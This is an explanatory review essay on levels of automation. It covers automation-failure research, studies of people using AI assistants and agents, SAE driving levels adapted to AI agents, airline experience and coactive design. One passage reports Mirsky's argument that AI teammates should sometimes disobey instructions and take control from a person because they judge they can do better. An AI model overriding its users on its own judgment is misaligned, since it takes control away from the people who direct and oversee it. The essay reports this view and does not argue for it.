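*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly, counting only breakdowns of the automation itself, or too broadly, counting almost anything the operator doesn't expect. Skraaning and Jamieson wanted to include what they called systemic failures, in which connected parts work badly together. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, the automation failed because its software, working as designed, responded to false sensor data.

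Fifteen commentaries followed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted an even wider view that would place failures within a system of several people and machines. Skraaning and Jamieson worried that if every bad outcome counts as an automation failure, experimenters can no longer tell what they are testing. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that people respond differently to each type of failure in their classification.

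A stuck valve can reasonably count as an automation failure if it stops the automation from doing its job, and slides from a 2021 talk for the National Academies give a stuck hydraulic valve as an example. A procedure system that tells the crew to do the wrong thing is a different kind of failure. The simulator study is decent evidence about failures like the stuck valve but very little evidence about wrong instructions.

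These disputes stem from a disagreement about whether the trade-off is a universal rule that designers can apply in any control room, or only a tendency that training and good displays can weaken. One good counterexample would seriously weaken the case for a universal rule, but a few null results wouldn't refute a tendency. However, a designer wants to know what will happen in a particular control room, and a tendency of unknown strength is much less useful for that.

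The claim about routine performance therefore holds up quite well for laboratory tasks. The claim about performance when automation fails has moderate support there, mostly from studies of students, and is unproven for experts doing complex work. Wickens and colleagues themselves called its application to real work settings an open issue. This uncertainty matters more for an agent that helps run a power station than for a consumer chatbot.

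### How much should the assistant do?

People often work faster and better with a generative assistant than without one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), which covers randomised trials, finds these gains even on complex tasks, especially for people who perform poorly on their own. The results vary more when the task is ambiguous, and some participants rely on the AI passively. This broadly supports the routine half of the trade-off. But a trial that gives only one group an assistant compares some automation with none, so it doesn't show whether an assistant that does more is better than one that does less.

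Only a few experiments vary how much the assistant does, and they vary different things. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the suggestions in a writing task, offering either the next sentence or the next paragraph. Both are Level 4 on the classical scale, although suggesting a paragraph takes over more of the writing, so the level couldn't have predicted any difference between the two.

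Deng (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Solving Simple Programming Tasks*, varied who took the initiative. Fifteen high school students solved three programming problems, using a different version of ChatGPT for each problem. One version answered only when asked, another offered suggestions automatically, and the third worked through the problem in conversation with the student. The students finished significantly faster with the conversational version than with either of the others.

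Students did not do best with the version that offered suggestions automatically, as they should have if more initiative from the assistant were all that mattered. This suggests that how person and assistant exchange information can matter more than how much the assistant does unasked. The evidence is weak, though, because the study had only 15 students, all at one level of experience, and finishing quickly doesn't show that a student learned to program.

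### Approving the plan and approving the action

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the classical research. In it, 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and all its actions were simulated.

The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action. He and colleagues varied whether the user took part in planning and whether the user took part in execution, which gave four conditions:

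| | Agent executes alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plans alone** | User accepts the plan and the result | User accepts the plan but can correct actions |
| **User edits the plan** | User can correct the plan but accepts the result | User can correct both |

Users who took part in planning could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Splitting mattered because the agent performed only one action per main step, so if a step contained two actions, one of them might never happen. Users who took part in execution saw each action before it ran and could let it proceed, comment on it and have the agent try again, or choose a different action themselves. Letting an action proceed is Level 5 on the classical scale, applied to one action at a time.

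The researchers chose the six tasks so that the agent's initial plan was correct for three and imperfect for the other three. They scored the quality of the final plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the agent's actions produced the right result. They also asked users whether they trusted the plan and the execution. They counted trust as well calibrated if users trusted a correct plan or result, or distrusted a faulty one.

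Taking part helped users repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, which could improve the agent's results. But users also found the work mentally demanding and felt less confident in their decisions. In some tasks their involvement made the plan worse, and edits could harm a plan that was already perfect but not improve it.

Users who took part also didn't become better at judging when to trust the agent. He and colleagues had expected that checking the agent's work would make people more critical of it. They suggest that plausible plans misled users into trusting an agent that was wrong. An approval step may not by itself make users careful, because people can review and approve a plan and still be mistaken about whether it will work.

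The pattern looks a little like the routine-failure trade-off. More automation can help when the agent's plan is right, since people can't spoil it, and hurt when the plan is faulty, since nobody corrects it. But in the classical account, people lose the ability to deal with a failure because the machine has been doing the work, whereas users in the fully automatic condition here had no chance to deal with one. Their results measure how good the agent was on its own, not whether automation had dulled their attention.

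The choice of tasks also makes the results harder to interpret. Participants in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with imperfect plans (a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a television repair) as riskier than the three with correct plans. If users behaved differently when the plan was faulty, the experiment can't show whether they were responding to the fault or being more careful because money was involved.

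### When the assistant is wrong or gone

None of the experiments by Dhillon, Deng and He and their colleagues properly tests the failure half of the trade-off. A proper test would have people use assistants that do different amounts of the work, get used to them working well, and then face a failure. The study by He and colleagues included faulty plans, but participants had not first seen a long run of good ones that might have made them complacent.

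In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played the board game Othello with an AI assistant and then without it. Playing without the assistant is close to what the classical experiments measured, which was how people performed after the automation failed. But the study didn't vary how much the assistant was allowed to do. All participants had to have at least five exchanges with the assistant, and the researchers then examined what they had talked about.

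People who did well alone had used the assistant for an average of 5.54 turns, and people who did badly had used it for 5.56. The similarity is unsurprising given the five-turn minimum. Still, counting messages is a poor way to measure reliance on an assistant, since one player might ask why a move is good while another just asks for the next move.

In the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), programmers who supervise coding agents described failures that jolted them into checking the agent's work again. The researchers then designed a controlled study with repeated tasks to test whether this renewed attention lasts beyond the failure that caused it. They combined measures of the finished work's quality with eye tracking, physiological signals, records of on-screen activity and participants' own reports of how engaged they felt.

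The trade-off depends heavily on whether the attention lasts. If one visible mistake makes people check carefully for the next month, a highly automated assistant that occasionally makes obvious mistakes might be safer than one that almost never does. If attention fades by the next task, people will be just as vulnerable to the next mistake, particularly if it is harder to see.

The company with the complaints desk could run the missing experiment cheaply. It could give some staff an assistant that only summarises each complaint and others an assistant that also drafts the remedy. After a few weeks of good results, it could put some wrong summaries and wrong drafts into practice cases, count how many the staff catch, and then have everyone handle a day's practice cases without the assistant. Comparing the two groups would show how much time the extra automation saved in the first weeks and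 how many errors it added in the later tests.

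## Do the levels of driving automation carry over to AI assistants?

The best-known levels of automation outside engineering are probably the six for cars. They come from J3016, a standard that an association of engineers first issued in 2014. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 5 a system can drive anywhere that a reasonably skilled person could. AI researchers have since copied these levels for assistants and agents.

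The levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divide up a single job, the dynamic driving task. It covers what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, such as steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events and signalling. It leaves out deciding whether, when and where to travel.

The levels differ in who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds, who takes over when the system can't continue, and whether the system works only under stated conditions, called its operational design domain. A domain might be motorways in fair weather, or a military base in daylight at no more than 25 mph.

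| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0:** no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| **1:** driver assistance | Person does one, system does the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| **2:** partial driving automation | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| **3:** conditional driving automation | System | System | Person | Limited |
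| **4:** high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| **5:** full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Level 3 is the first level at which the person may stop watching the road. Suppose a car using a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene that the feature can't handle. The system alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they take over. Until then this person, the "fallback-ready user", doesn't have to supervise, but must be able to drive and must notice an alert or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre.

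At Level 4 the system has to keep the car safe even if nobody takes over. If a car with a Level 4 motorway feature reaches the end of the motorway while the person is asleep, the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Level 5 works the same way, but the designers have set no limits on roads, weather or time of day. A Level 5 car may still have to wait out a blizzard that a human driver couldn't drive through either.

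SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaced the 2021 edition in September 2026. It keeps Levels 0 to 5 but gives them longer descriptions.

### Roles and rankings

In the 2021 edition, SAE International calls the levels of driving automation "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories and a higher number doesn't imply a better or more sophisticated system. For example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because the track keeps nearly everything unexpected out of their way. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

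The shuttle can have the higher level because the scale combines a system's role with the conditions in which it performs that role. SAE International acknowledges that it merged these two separate matters for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both the level and the domain, such as Level 4 at low speed in a particular city centre. SAE calls this pair a usage specification.

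The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the feature to do, so nobody can measure the level by testing the car. The level doesn't automatically change if the system or the person later misbehaves. For example, someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the fallback-ready user, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

The levels therefore describe what people are supposed to do and can't predict whether they will do it. They don't certify safety either, and SAE International warns against calling a feature unsafe merely because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4.

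In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) reviewed criticism of the standard and found that people rank the levels anyway. Some critics say the scale makes more automation look inherently better, and airlines had similar trouble with numbered levels for pilots. The ranking is partly understandable, because the system's share of the work never shrinks as the numbers rise, and SAE International itself writes of a "step-wise progression through the levels".

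### Criticism from within driving

Level 3 has drawn particular criticism, including Toshiyuki Inagaki and Sheridan's 2019 critique of its definition. As Kim and colleagues summarise the problem, Level 3 doesn't adequately capture the driver's actual authority and involvement.

SAE International's standard defines Level 3 partly by the expectation that the person will respond appropriately to an alert, but the person might have fainted. The car may have a backup that stops it in its lane, though SAE puts that backup outside the taxonomy. So two cars can both be Level 3 even if one would stop by itself and the other would disengage. On the classical ten-level scale, the car that stops resembles Level 6, where the machine acts if the person stays silent. Researchers have looked at adapting that scale for driving, but Kim and colleagues note that its levels cause confusion too.

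Another objection is to how the standard divides up driving. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* that watching the road and controlling the car aren't separate jobs for a human. A Level 2 driver responds to a hazard by steering or braking, which the scale assigns to the system. Drivers who no longer control the car from moment to moment also become less engaged, so they respond less well when they have to take over. Automation adds work too, such as monitoring the system and deciding when to use it.

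The standard also excludes some useful technology, because it covers only systems that do part of the driving on a sustained basis, both responding to events and continuing to operate between them. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision may still be Level 0. This is consistent, because the levels describe roles, but buyers can't use them to compare cars' automatic emergency braking.

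Even specialists can get this boundary wrong. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, although SAE International excludes it by name. They describe it as keeping the car centred in its lane, which sounds more like lane centring, a feature that steers continuously and does count as Level 1.

Ordinary drivers have had trouble too. In July 2018, Seppelt and colleagues, from the MIT AgeLab and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports, surveyed 292 people online to test whether plainer terms would help. They tried three sets of alternative terms in three rounds, each with different people. In the first two rounds, half the sample saw the SAE terms and definitions and the other half saw an alternative set. In the third, everyone saw the third alternative.

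The alternatives had mixed benefits. With either taxonomy, people were best at telling apart the extremes, where the person does all of the driving or none of it. Seppelt and colleagues therefore proposed telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding", at least until someone finds a way to teach the finer distinctions.

The survey gives stronger evidence that the middle levels confuse people than that any particular wording would help. It recruited participants through notices and the websites of two transport research groups, so they may have known more about cars than most buyers. The alternatives also changed the definitions, not just the names. For example, they replaced Level 3 with a "self-driving test vehicle" under professional supervision.

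The 2026 revision seems to address this confusion. SAE International changed the short descriptions to make the levels easier to tell apart, but warned that they are not the definitions. The new description of Level 2 includes what the old name, "partial driving automation", left out, which is that the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed.

### Six levels for agents

A 2019 taxonomy for virtual assistants was an attempt to grade them in this way before today's agents existed. More recently, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels for one dimension of a broader profile of AI agents, while others have copied the whole scale.

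A data agent uses an AI model to manage, prepare or analyse data. In *A Survey of Data Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain that the term covers both simple tools that answer one query and systems that plan and run an entire analysis. They compare this to the confusion over "self-driving" and propose levels from L0 to L5 modelled on J3016. The levels depend on who plans the workflow, who interacts with the data and who is accountable for the task.

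In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) adapted the vehicle levels for robots and software in general. The paper argues that AI teammates should sometimes override an instruction, as a guide dog does when it refuses to lead its handler in front of a car. It uses the scale to show what such disobedience would involve at different levels of autonomy.

Comparing the person's role at each level shows how far the copies have moved from the original:

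| Level | In a car | With a data agent | With Mirsky-style robots and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Drives | Does all the work | Programs a fixed routine |
| **1** | Drives, with help on steering or speed | Asks questions, then checks and uses the answers | Does the task with support |
| **2** | Watches the road and responds | Designs and manages the workflow | Hands over well-defined parts of the task |
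| **3** | Takes over when necessary | Supervises while the agent plans and runs the workflow | Takes over when the agent asks |
| **4** | Rides as a passenger within the domain | Looks on while the agent finds problems and solves them | Can override the agent |
| **5** | Rides as a passenger anywhere | Isn't needed | Isn't needed |

A driver may stop watching in a Level 3 car until the system alerts them, but the user of an L3 data agent has to keep supervising it, because Zhu and colleagues don't remove supervision until L4. Someone used to the car could therefore make a serious mistake by leaving the agent unsupervised.

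Mirsky's Level 3 is much closer to the original. The agent works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control back. The example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. The robot therefore has to recognise its own limits, which may well be harder than stitching.

But in Mirsky's account of disobedience at Level 3, the agent takes control from the person for a while because it can do better. Mirsky calls this the exact opposite of a car handing control to its driver. A buyer would want to know which of the two an agent might do, but can't tell from the label "Level 3".

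Level 1 is also imprecise. Mirsky illustrates it with a grammar checker that changes nothing unless the user approves, but later puts checkers that correct errors without permission at the same level. The classical scale separates these cases, placing systems that ask first at Level 5 and systems that act and then report at Level 7.

The top levels of both copies include choosing goals or strategy, which the driving levels leave out. Even a Level 5 car goes where somebody sends it, because choosing the destination isn't part of the dynamic driving task. An L4 data agent looks for problems worth investigating, and an L5 one invents new methods. Mirsky's example of Level 5 is a digital agronomist that runs a farm and revises its long-term strategy.

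These levels partly concern who sets the goals, which is separate from how much supervision the work needs. A company might want an agent that completes any assigned analysis without supervision but never chooses what to analyse. On the scale of Zhu and colleagues, this agent fits neither L3, because it needs too little supervision, nor L4, because it doesn't choose its own tasks.

People who adapt the driving levels to AI assistants also describe their levels as degrees of autonomy, a word that J3016 avoids. SAE International objects that people use "autonomous" inconsistently, sometimes only for Level 5 and sometimes for every level. It adds that even the most advanced driving systems aren't self-governing, since they follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

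### Who answers for a mistake?

Zhu and colleagues chose J3016 as their model partly because they believe it has clarified who is accountable when something goes wrong. They worry that if a data agent leaks data or produces a misleading analysis, nobody will know whether to blame the operator or the vendor. But SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal. A court that knows the person's role was to supervise would still have to decide how much of the damage they should pay for.

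The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which has inspired a liability taxonomy for AI, sets out who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The government can authorise a car as self-driving, and a company must then answer for the way it drives itself. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car issues a "transition demand", that person must take over, and they become responsible for the driving again when the time allowed for the handover ends.

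This arrangement could suit some agents, but it needs an authority to approve the feature, a record of when it was on and a clear moment when responsibility shifts. Suppose an employee asks an assistant for an email, rewrites half of it and sends it with a mistake in a sentence the assistant wrote. The assistant never took over responsibility for the email or handed it back. A court would have to consider what the employee and the vendor could each reasonably have done, and an SAE-style level wouldn't help much with that.

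### Task, domain and takeover

The scales copied from driving automation depend on an assistant's work being similar to driving. That similarity could fail in the task, the domain or the takeover.

Driving is one continuous task with a known list of parts, so it makes sense to ask whether a system does all of it, and a system reaches Level 3 only when it does. A general-purpose assistant has no such list, so an agent could reach the same level just because somebody described its job differently, as with the letter to the landlord.

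Many assistants don't work continuously. A chatbot answers and then does nothing until the next message. If the driving standard's requirement for sustained operation applied to assistants, an agent that watches an inbox all day would probably meet it, but a chatbot that answers a single question might not.

The operational design domain is even harder to transfer. SAE International expects features at Levels 3 and 4 to monitor their own limits and refuse to operate outside them. A general-purpose assistant will discuss tax, poetry and medical symptoms in the same conversation. It may refuse requests it isn't permitted to help with, such as planning a burglary, but users can't learn from those refusals which tax questions it can answer reliably.

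At Level 5, a driving system has an unlimited domain, which means that its designers intend it to cope wherever a skilled driver could, with nobody supervising. An AI assistant without a declared domain does not reach Level 5 just by accepting every question, because this doesn't show that its designers intend it to handle every question unsupervised. Its domain is unstated, and the driving scale has no category for that.

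Handing control back to a person also works differently for an assistant. A Level 3 car has to detect that it is about to leave the domain it was designed for, alert the person and keep driving long enough for them to respond. An assistant that invents a court case in a legal memo may give no alert, because nothing in the exchange has marked the sentence as a failure. The user finds out later, when it is too late to take over and they can only repair the mistake.

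AI assistants often stop to ask questions, but a user who answers isn't necessarily taking over the task. SAE International describes a driverless car that stops for an object in its lane. A person working remotely looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car is still at Level 4, because the person gave advice and the system did all the driving. An agent does something similar when it asks which of two customers named Smith the user means and then carries on. Counting how often an agent asks for help is therefore not enough to determine its level, because it also matters whether the person answers a question or has to finish the job.

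### An agent confined to a database

A narrow agent can have a fixed task, a stated domain and a defined takeover. Suppose the company with the complaints desk builds an agent for its orders database. Every night, the agent finds parcels that arrived more than ten days late and records the refund due. Its domain is orders below £100, placed in pounds on the company's own website, with a delivery date from the courier. The agent leaves the record of any other order unchanged and passes it to a member of staff.

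The driving levels describe this agent quite well. If someone has to watch every refund and catch the errors, the arrangement resembles Level 2. If staff deal only with the orders that the agent passes on, it is at Level 3 or 4, depending on what happens when nobody responds. If an order can wait safely in a queue until Monday, like a car parked on the hard shoulder, the agent has reached a minimal risk condition without help, which points to Level 4.

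Level 3 may cause less trouble in offices than on roads, because an employee may have hours to respond, while a driver has seconds. Many databases can also cancel an unfinished set of changes and restore the earlier records, so stopping halfway does little harm. But employees may need those hours, since they may have to read through hundreds of changes to see what is happening, whereas a driver can look through the windscreen. An agent also can't always undo what it has done, for example if it has already sent forty of a hundred emails.

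Restricting which records an agent can reach is also easier than making sure it interprets them correctly. Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent that misreads the structure of a database can write incorrect queries, which lead to misleading analysis and bad decisions. Suppose the refund agent treats a column as the delivery date when it actually records when the courier collected the parcel. Every query would run without an error message, but many of the refunds would be wrong. Nothing would prompt the agent to request help unless its designers had given it something to check the dates against, such as a sample of the courier's own records.

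A company buying such an agent would learn more from a usage specification than from a level alone. If the specification were "Level 4 for late-parcel refunds below £100, on website orders with a courier's delivery date", the buyer would know what the agent should do alone and where it should stop. The buyer could then test the agent on old orders inside and outside those limits. The tests wouldn't prove that the level was correct, but they could show that the agent didn't meet it.

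The example of the narrow agent supports the original driving levels better than it supports the version for data agents. Zhu and colleagues expect an L3 agent to handle a wide range of tasks and go beyond workflows that people have defined. To move up their scale, a data agent has to give up the fixed task and narrow domain that made it resemble a car. Under the driving levels, the refund agent could reach Level 4 while handling only late parcels, just as an airport shuttle can while running only on its track.

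## Why do critics say that a single scale misdescribes shared work?

Some critics think levels of automation would be a poor guide to shared work even if everyone agreed on their wording. Much of the argument appeared in 2018, when a journal published an article by David Kaber with replies from other specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Kaber had earlier helped develop a level scale.

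According to EE World, Kaber's article listed several complaints about the levels, including that they don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and that they address the wrong design question, but he still wanted to repair them. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, explains that designers need an account of how each level affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. His example was a more detailed version of the driving levels, in which the person has more to do at Level 3.

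### Automation changes the job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticized the thinking behind lists like the one Fitts made in 1951, which compare what "men are better at" with what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). People who use such a list to divide work assume that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the job. Dekker and Woods argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so counting who does what cannot reveal its real effects. They thought the more pressing question was how to make people and machines "get along together".

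Critics call this assumption the substitution myth. People can easily make this mistake with a scale of levels, because a higher level seems to mean simply that the person has less to do.

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, reviewed studies of people using generative AI and found that the work had changed in the way Dekker and Woods described. Users produce less themselves and spend more time evaluating the assistant's output. Some programmers said working with Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, felt like proofreading.

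Simkute and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which some programmers used Copilot and others used traditional autocomplete. The Copilot users more often failed to complete their tasks, and those who finished were no faster. The experimenters suggested that checking the generated code was the bottleneck, since it often led people into fruitless debugging. In another study, a programmer said that errors were harder to see because, in effect, someone else had written the code.

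Both tools belong at about Level 3 or 4 on the classical scale, although Copilot gave people much more unfamiliar code to read.

Simkute and colleagues also found that suggestions interrupt people, that writing prompts is a new task, and that automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. In medicine, AI-written records may leave doctors less familiar with a patient's history, so they spend extra time analysing the record. A hospital that counted record-writing as automated would miss that extra time.

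The coding studies tested early tools, and current ones are much better, so users may no longer lose time. The shift to evaluation probably remains, because someone still has to judge the code or accept it unread.

Supporters of levels can reasonably reply that the design procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues already allows for such effects, and that designers go wrong by stopping after they choose the levels. Kaber's more detailed levels would help, because each level's description could include the checking work it creates.

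Writing those descriptions takes data on how people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 assessment that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will", and they think it has held up. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), a reply to Kaber, is more hopeful, because mass data collection might let researchers study automation in everyday use. Vendors of AI assistants could log every exchange, which cockpit designers could not do in 1985. But a log can show that a user accepted a paragraph, and not necessarily whether they read it.

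### Airlines that gave up rigid levels

Airlines found that cockpit automation doesn't follow a single ordered scale, in which reaching the fourth level means having passed the first three.

The evidence comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint US group of regulators and industry that studied how crews manage an aircraft's flight path. NBAA (2014) reports that its 34 members drew on accidents, incidents, normal flights and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. Jamieson and Skraaning quote the group's finding that several airlines' policies at first defined levels of automation as a simple, rigid hierarchy. After using these definitions in training and in flight, several of the airlines concluded that the definitions were based on "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". They changed their policies to let pilots use whatever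 combination of features suited the situation.

An aircraft's automated features include the autopilot, which steers the aircraft, and the flight director, which shows the pilot where to steer. The autothrottle sets engine power, and the flight management system works out the route. Pilots can select these independently. One pilot might steer by hand with the autothrottle on, while another might let the autopilot steer and set the power by hand. Neither arrangement is obviously a higher level of automation than the other.

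If each of the four features is either on or off, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but a scale that adds them one at a time in a fixed order has only five levels. Real aircraft rule out some combinations and offer several modes within a feature, so the true numbers differ, but a short scale will still leave out arrangements that pilots use.

AI assistants have similar settings. One person might let an assistant search the web but not access files, and another might let it edit files but keep it offline. A company that wrote "staff may use assistants up to Level 5" would still have to specify which of these it allowed.

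Other engineers have had the same difficulty. Kaliardos (2022), writing from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says in *Enough Fluff* that specialists who approve an aircraft design may examine hundreds of functions and subfunctions. They don't use categories of automation, because categories hide details they need. In oil drilling, a technical group spent five or six meetings reviewing two level scales. Jamieson and Skraaning report that when a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone there found the idea useful, nobody said yes. This was a single workshop and not a survey, but the people there were looking for help with designing automation.

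Kaber offered driving as a counterexample, since SAE International had adopted levels for it. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the driving standard was a simplification that its stakeholders had agreed on, whereas the airlines had tried levels in practice. Both arguments can be right because they concern different uses of levels. Carmakers wanted a common name for a kind of feature, while airlines wanted to tell pilots what to switch on. Kaliardos accepts the carmakers' use and suggests that the driving levels may suit their descriptive purpose even though they compress a great deal.

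The working group reported what airlines had concluded from experience. That experience doesn't show that flights became safer without the rigid levels, which would require a comparison of the two policies. It is good evidence that such levels describe cockpit work badly, but weaker evidence about what should replace them.

### A level for each function and moment

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon its debate over definitions of levels of autonomy. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues quote the board's reasons at length in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013). A mission's functions change as it goes on, and many run at once. At any moment, people and computers may share each function differently. A drone might hold its own altitude while its operator aims the camera and both watch for other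 aircraft, so no single level describes all three functions.

This objection is mostly about how people use the scale. The board itself wrote that people often misread Sheridan's levels as implying that a vehicle operates at one level, and the original table graded one decision at a time. Mica Endsley, who had developed a scale with Kaber and replied to his article, avoids this problem in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. In her design model, designers choose a level for each function, such as guidance or targeting, and the level for a given task can change over time.

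Letting levels shift also creates a problem, because a change in one function affects what people need to know to perform another. Suppose an assistant normally drafts replies to customers, but sends them itself when its user is in a meeting. The user may later phone a customer without knowing what the assistant has promised, so the change in how messages are sent affects a call that involves no automation.

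Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels don't always have a clear order, even for one function at one moment. They divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA allowed. Because a failure would have been so costly, a sizeable team of engineers controlled them closely. A machine can also have more freedom than its abilities justify.

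An agent that books flights perfectly but must always ask first is like the rovers. Another agent might book without asking and often choose the wrong date. The second ranks higher on the classical scale but is the worse agent.

### What a level leaves the designer to work out

Terrence Fong's robot, built for a thesis in 2001, could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it was safe to drive through one. When it couldn't, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. If the person didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself.

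Level 6 is the nearest match on the classical scale, since the robot goes ahead if the person doesn't reply. But the robot's designer would still have to work out that the person needs a picture, that the robot must ask before it reaches the obstacle, and that the answer must change its route. A robot that sent only the words "Proceed? Yes/No" could be at the same level and be almost useless.

The critics consider this the most serious fault. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich replied to Kaber in 2018 that designers should define automation through its interaction with people. Johnson and Bradshaw had been arguing along these lines since 2011, when they and their colleagues complained in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the usual approaches to human-machine cooperation all relied on levels of autonomy to decide who gets which task.

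Jamieson and Skraaning found the same gap while planning highly automated nuclear plants. Research on levels gave them no useful guidance on whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents the rest, or on whether a crew member's exchanges with an agent should be private or open to the whole crew. An office that gives its staff several AI agents has to answer much the same questions.

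Supporters of levels didn't claim that a level specifies a screen's design. Kaber called the levels handy and argued that researchers should be reluctant to discard them without a suitable replacement. The levels give engineers a shared vocabulary and let researchers compare experiments. The 2014 meta-analysis couldn't have pooled its 18 studies without some ranking of more and less automation. According to Kaber's summary of the replies, Christopher Miller thought that dividing a complex problem into levels can help researchers isolate some causes of good or bad performance, but leaves out details that matter for designing the interaction.

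Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lack of a replacement is a bad reason to keep a faulty idea, and that keeping it discourages people from looking for a better one. They are right about the predictions, since a wrong forecast isn't useful even when nobody has a better one. Their argument is weaker against the vocabulary, because people who stop saying "Level 5" still need a short way to say that the machine waits for approval.

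### How coactive design works

The critics' main alternative is coactive design, a method for building robots that work with people, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set out in *Coactive Design* (2014). It starts from interdependence, the ways person and machine rely on each other to get shared work done. This reliance is "hard" when one party can't do the task without the other. It is "soft" when help is optional but would make the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain.

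Helping someone also creates new needs. A blind person with a guide dog has a way to avoid obstacles, but now has to control where the dog goes. The method builds in the substitution objection by requiring designers to look for the new work that each solution brings.

For each kind of support, designers ask three things:

- **Observability:** can each party see what it needs to know about the other, the task and the surroundings?
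- **Predictability:** can each party rely on what the other will do when planning its own actions?
- **Directability:** can each party influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning?

The aim is to have enough of each for the support the designers have chosen, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

They find out what support is possible with an interdependence analysis, which is a large table. It breaks the task into parts and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities that each part requires. It then considers each party in turn as the one doing the work, with the others as possible helpers, and colours every cell. The colours mean different things for the two roles:

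| Colour | Party doing the work | Party helping |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| **Yellow** | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| **Orange** | Can do part of it | Must help for it to succeed |
| **Red** | Can't do it | Can't help |

In 2013, Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. In one task, the robot had to walk to a hose, pick it up, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

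For example, the analysis divides walking to the hose into locating the hose, planning footsteps and keeping balance while walking. The robot could generate the footsteps and walk, but it couldn't recognise a hose. The operator could easily recognise one on video, but couldn't help with balance because the organisers had imposed a delay of at least half a second on the connection.

The team based much of the design on those ratings. Nobody could rescue the robot if it stumbled, so they worked hard to make its walking reliable. They wrote no software to recognise the hose, because it would never have been as reliable as the operator. The operator therefore needed to see the hose and have a way to tell the robot where it was. The team met both requirements with a virtual hose that the operator could drag into position on the screen. The software used the virtual hose's position to work out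 where the robot should stand and put its feet. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose moved away from the real one on the video, so the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back.

The designers had more choice in how to grasp the hose, since both the robot and the operator could position the hand, though neither was fully reliable. They supported both methods. They also gave the operator a virtual arm that turned red if the real arm couldn't reach the chosen position, so the operator could predict the robot's limits before it moved.

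The last part of the method is to check how each design choice affects everything else. The team tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful one and playing it back. This often failed, because the robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator no longer had a chance to check. Playing the recording one step at a time let the operator see a mistake coming but not correct it. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

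During the five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, and half ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered from every failure. On the classical scale, the first and last versions would differ by a few levels at most, and a designer who knew only the levels might have seen the change as a step backwards.

### A report with references

The same analysis applies to a person and an AI assistant writing a report together. The ratings below are illustrative and assume the assistant can search the web and open documents. A design team would have to test them.

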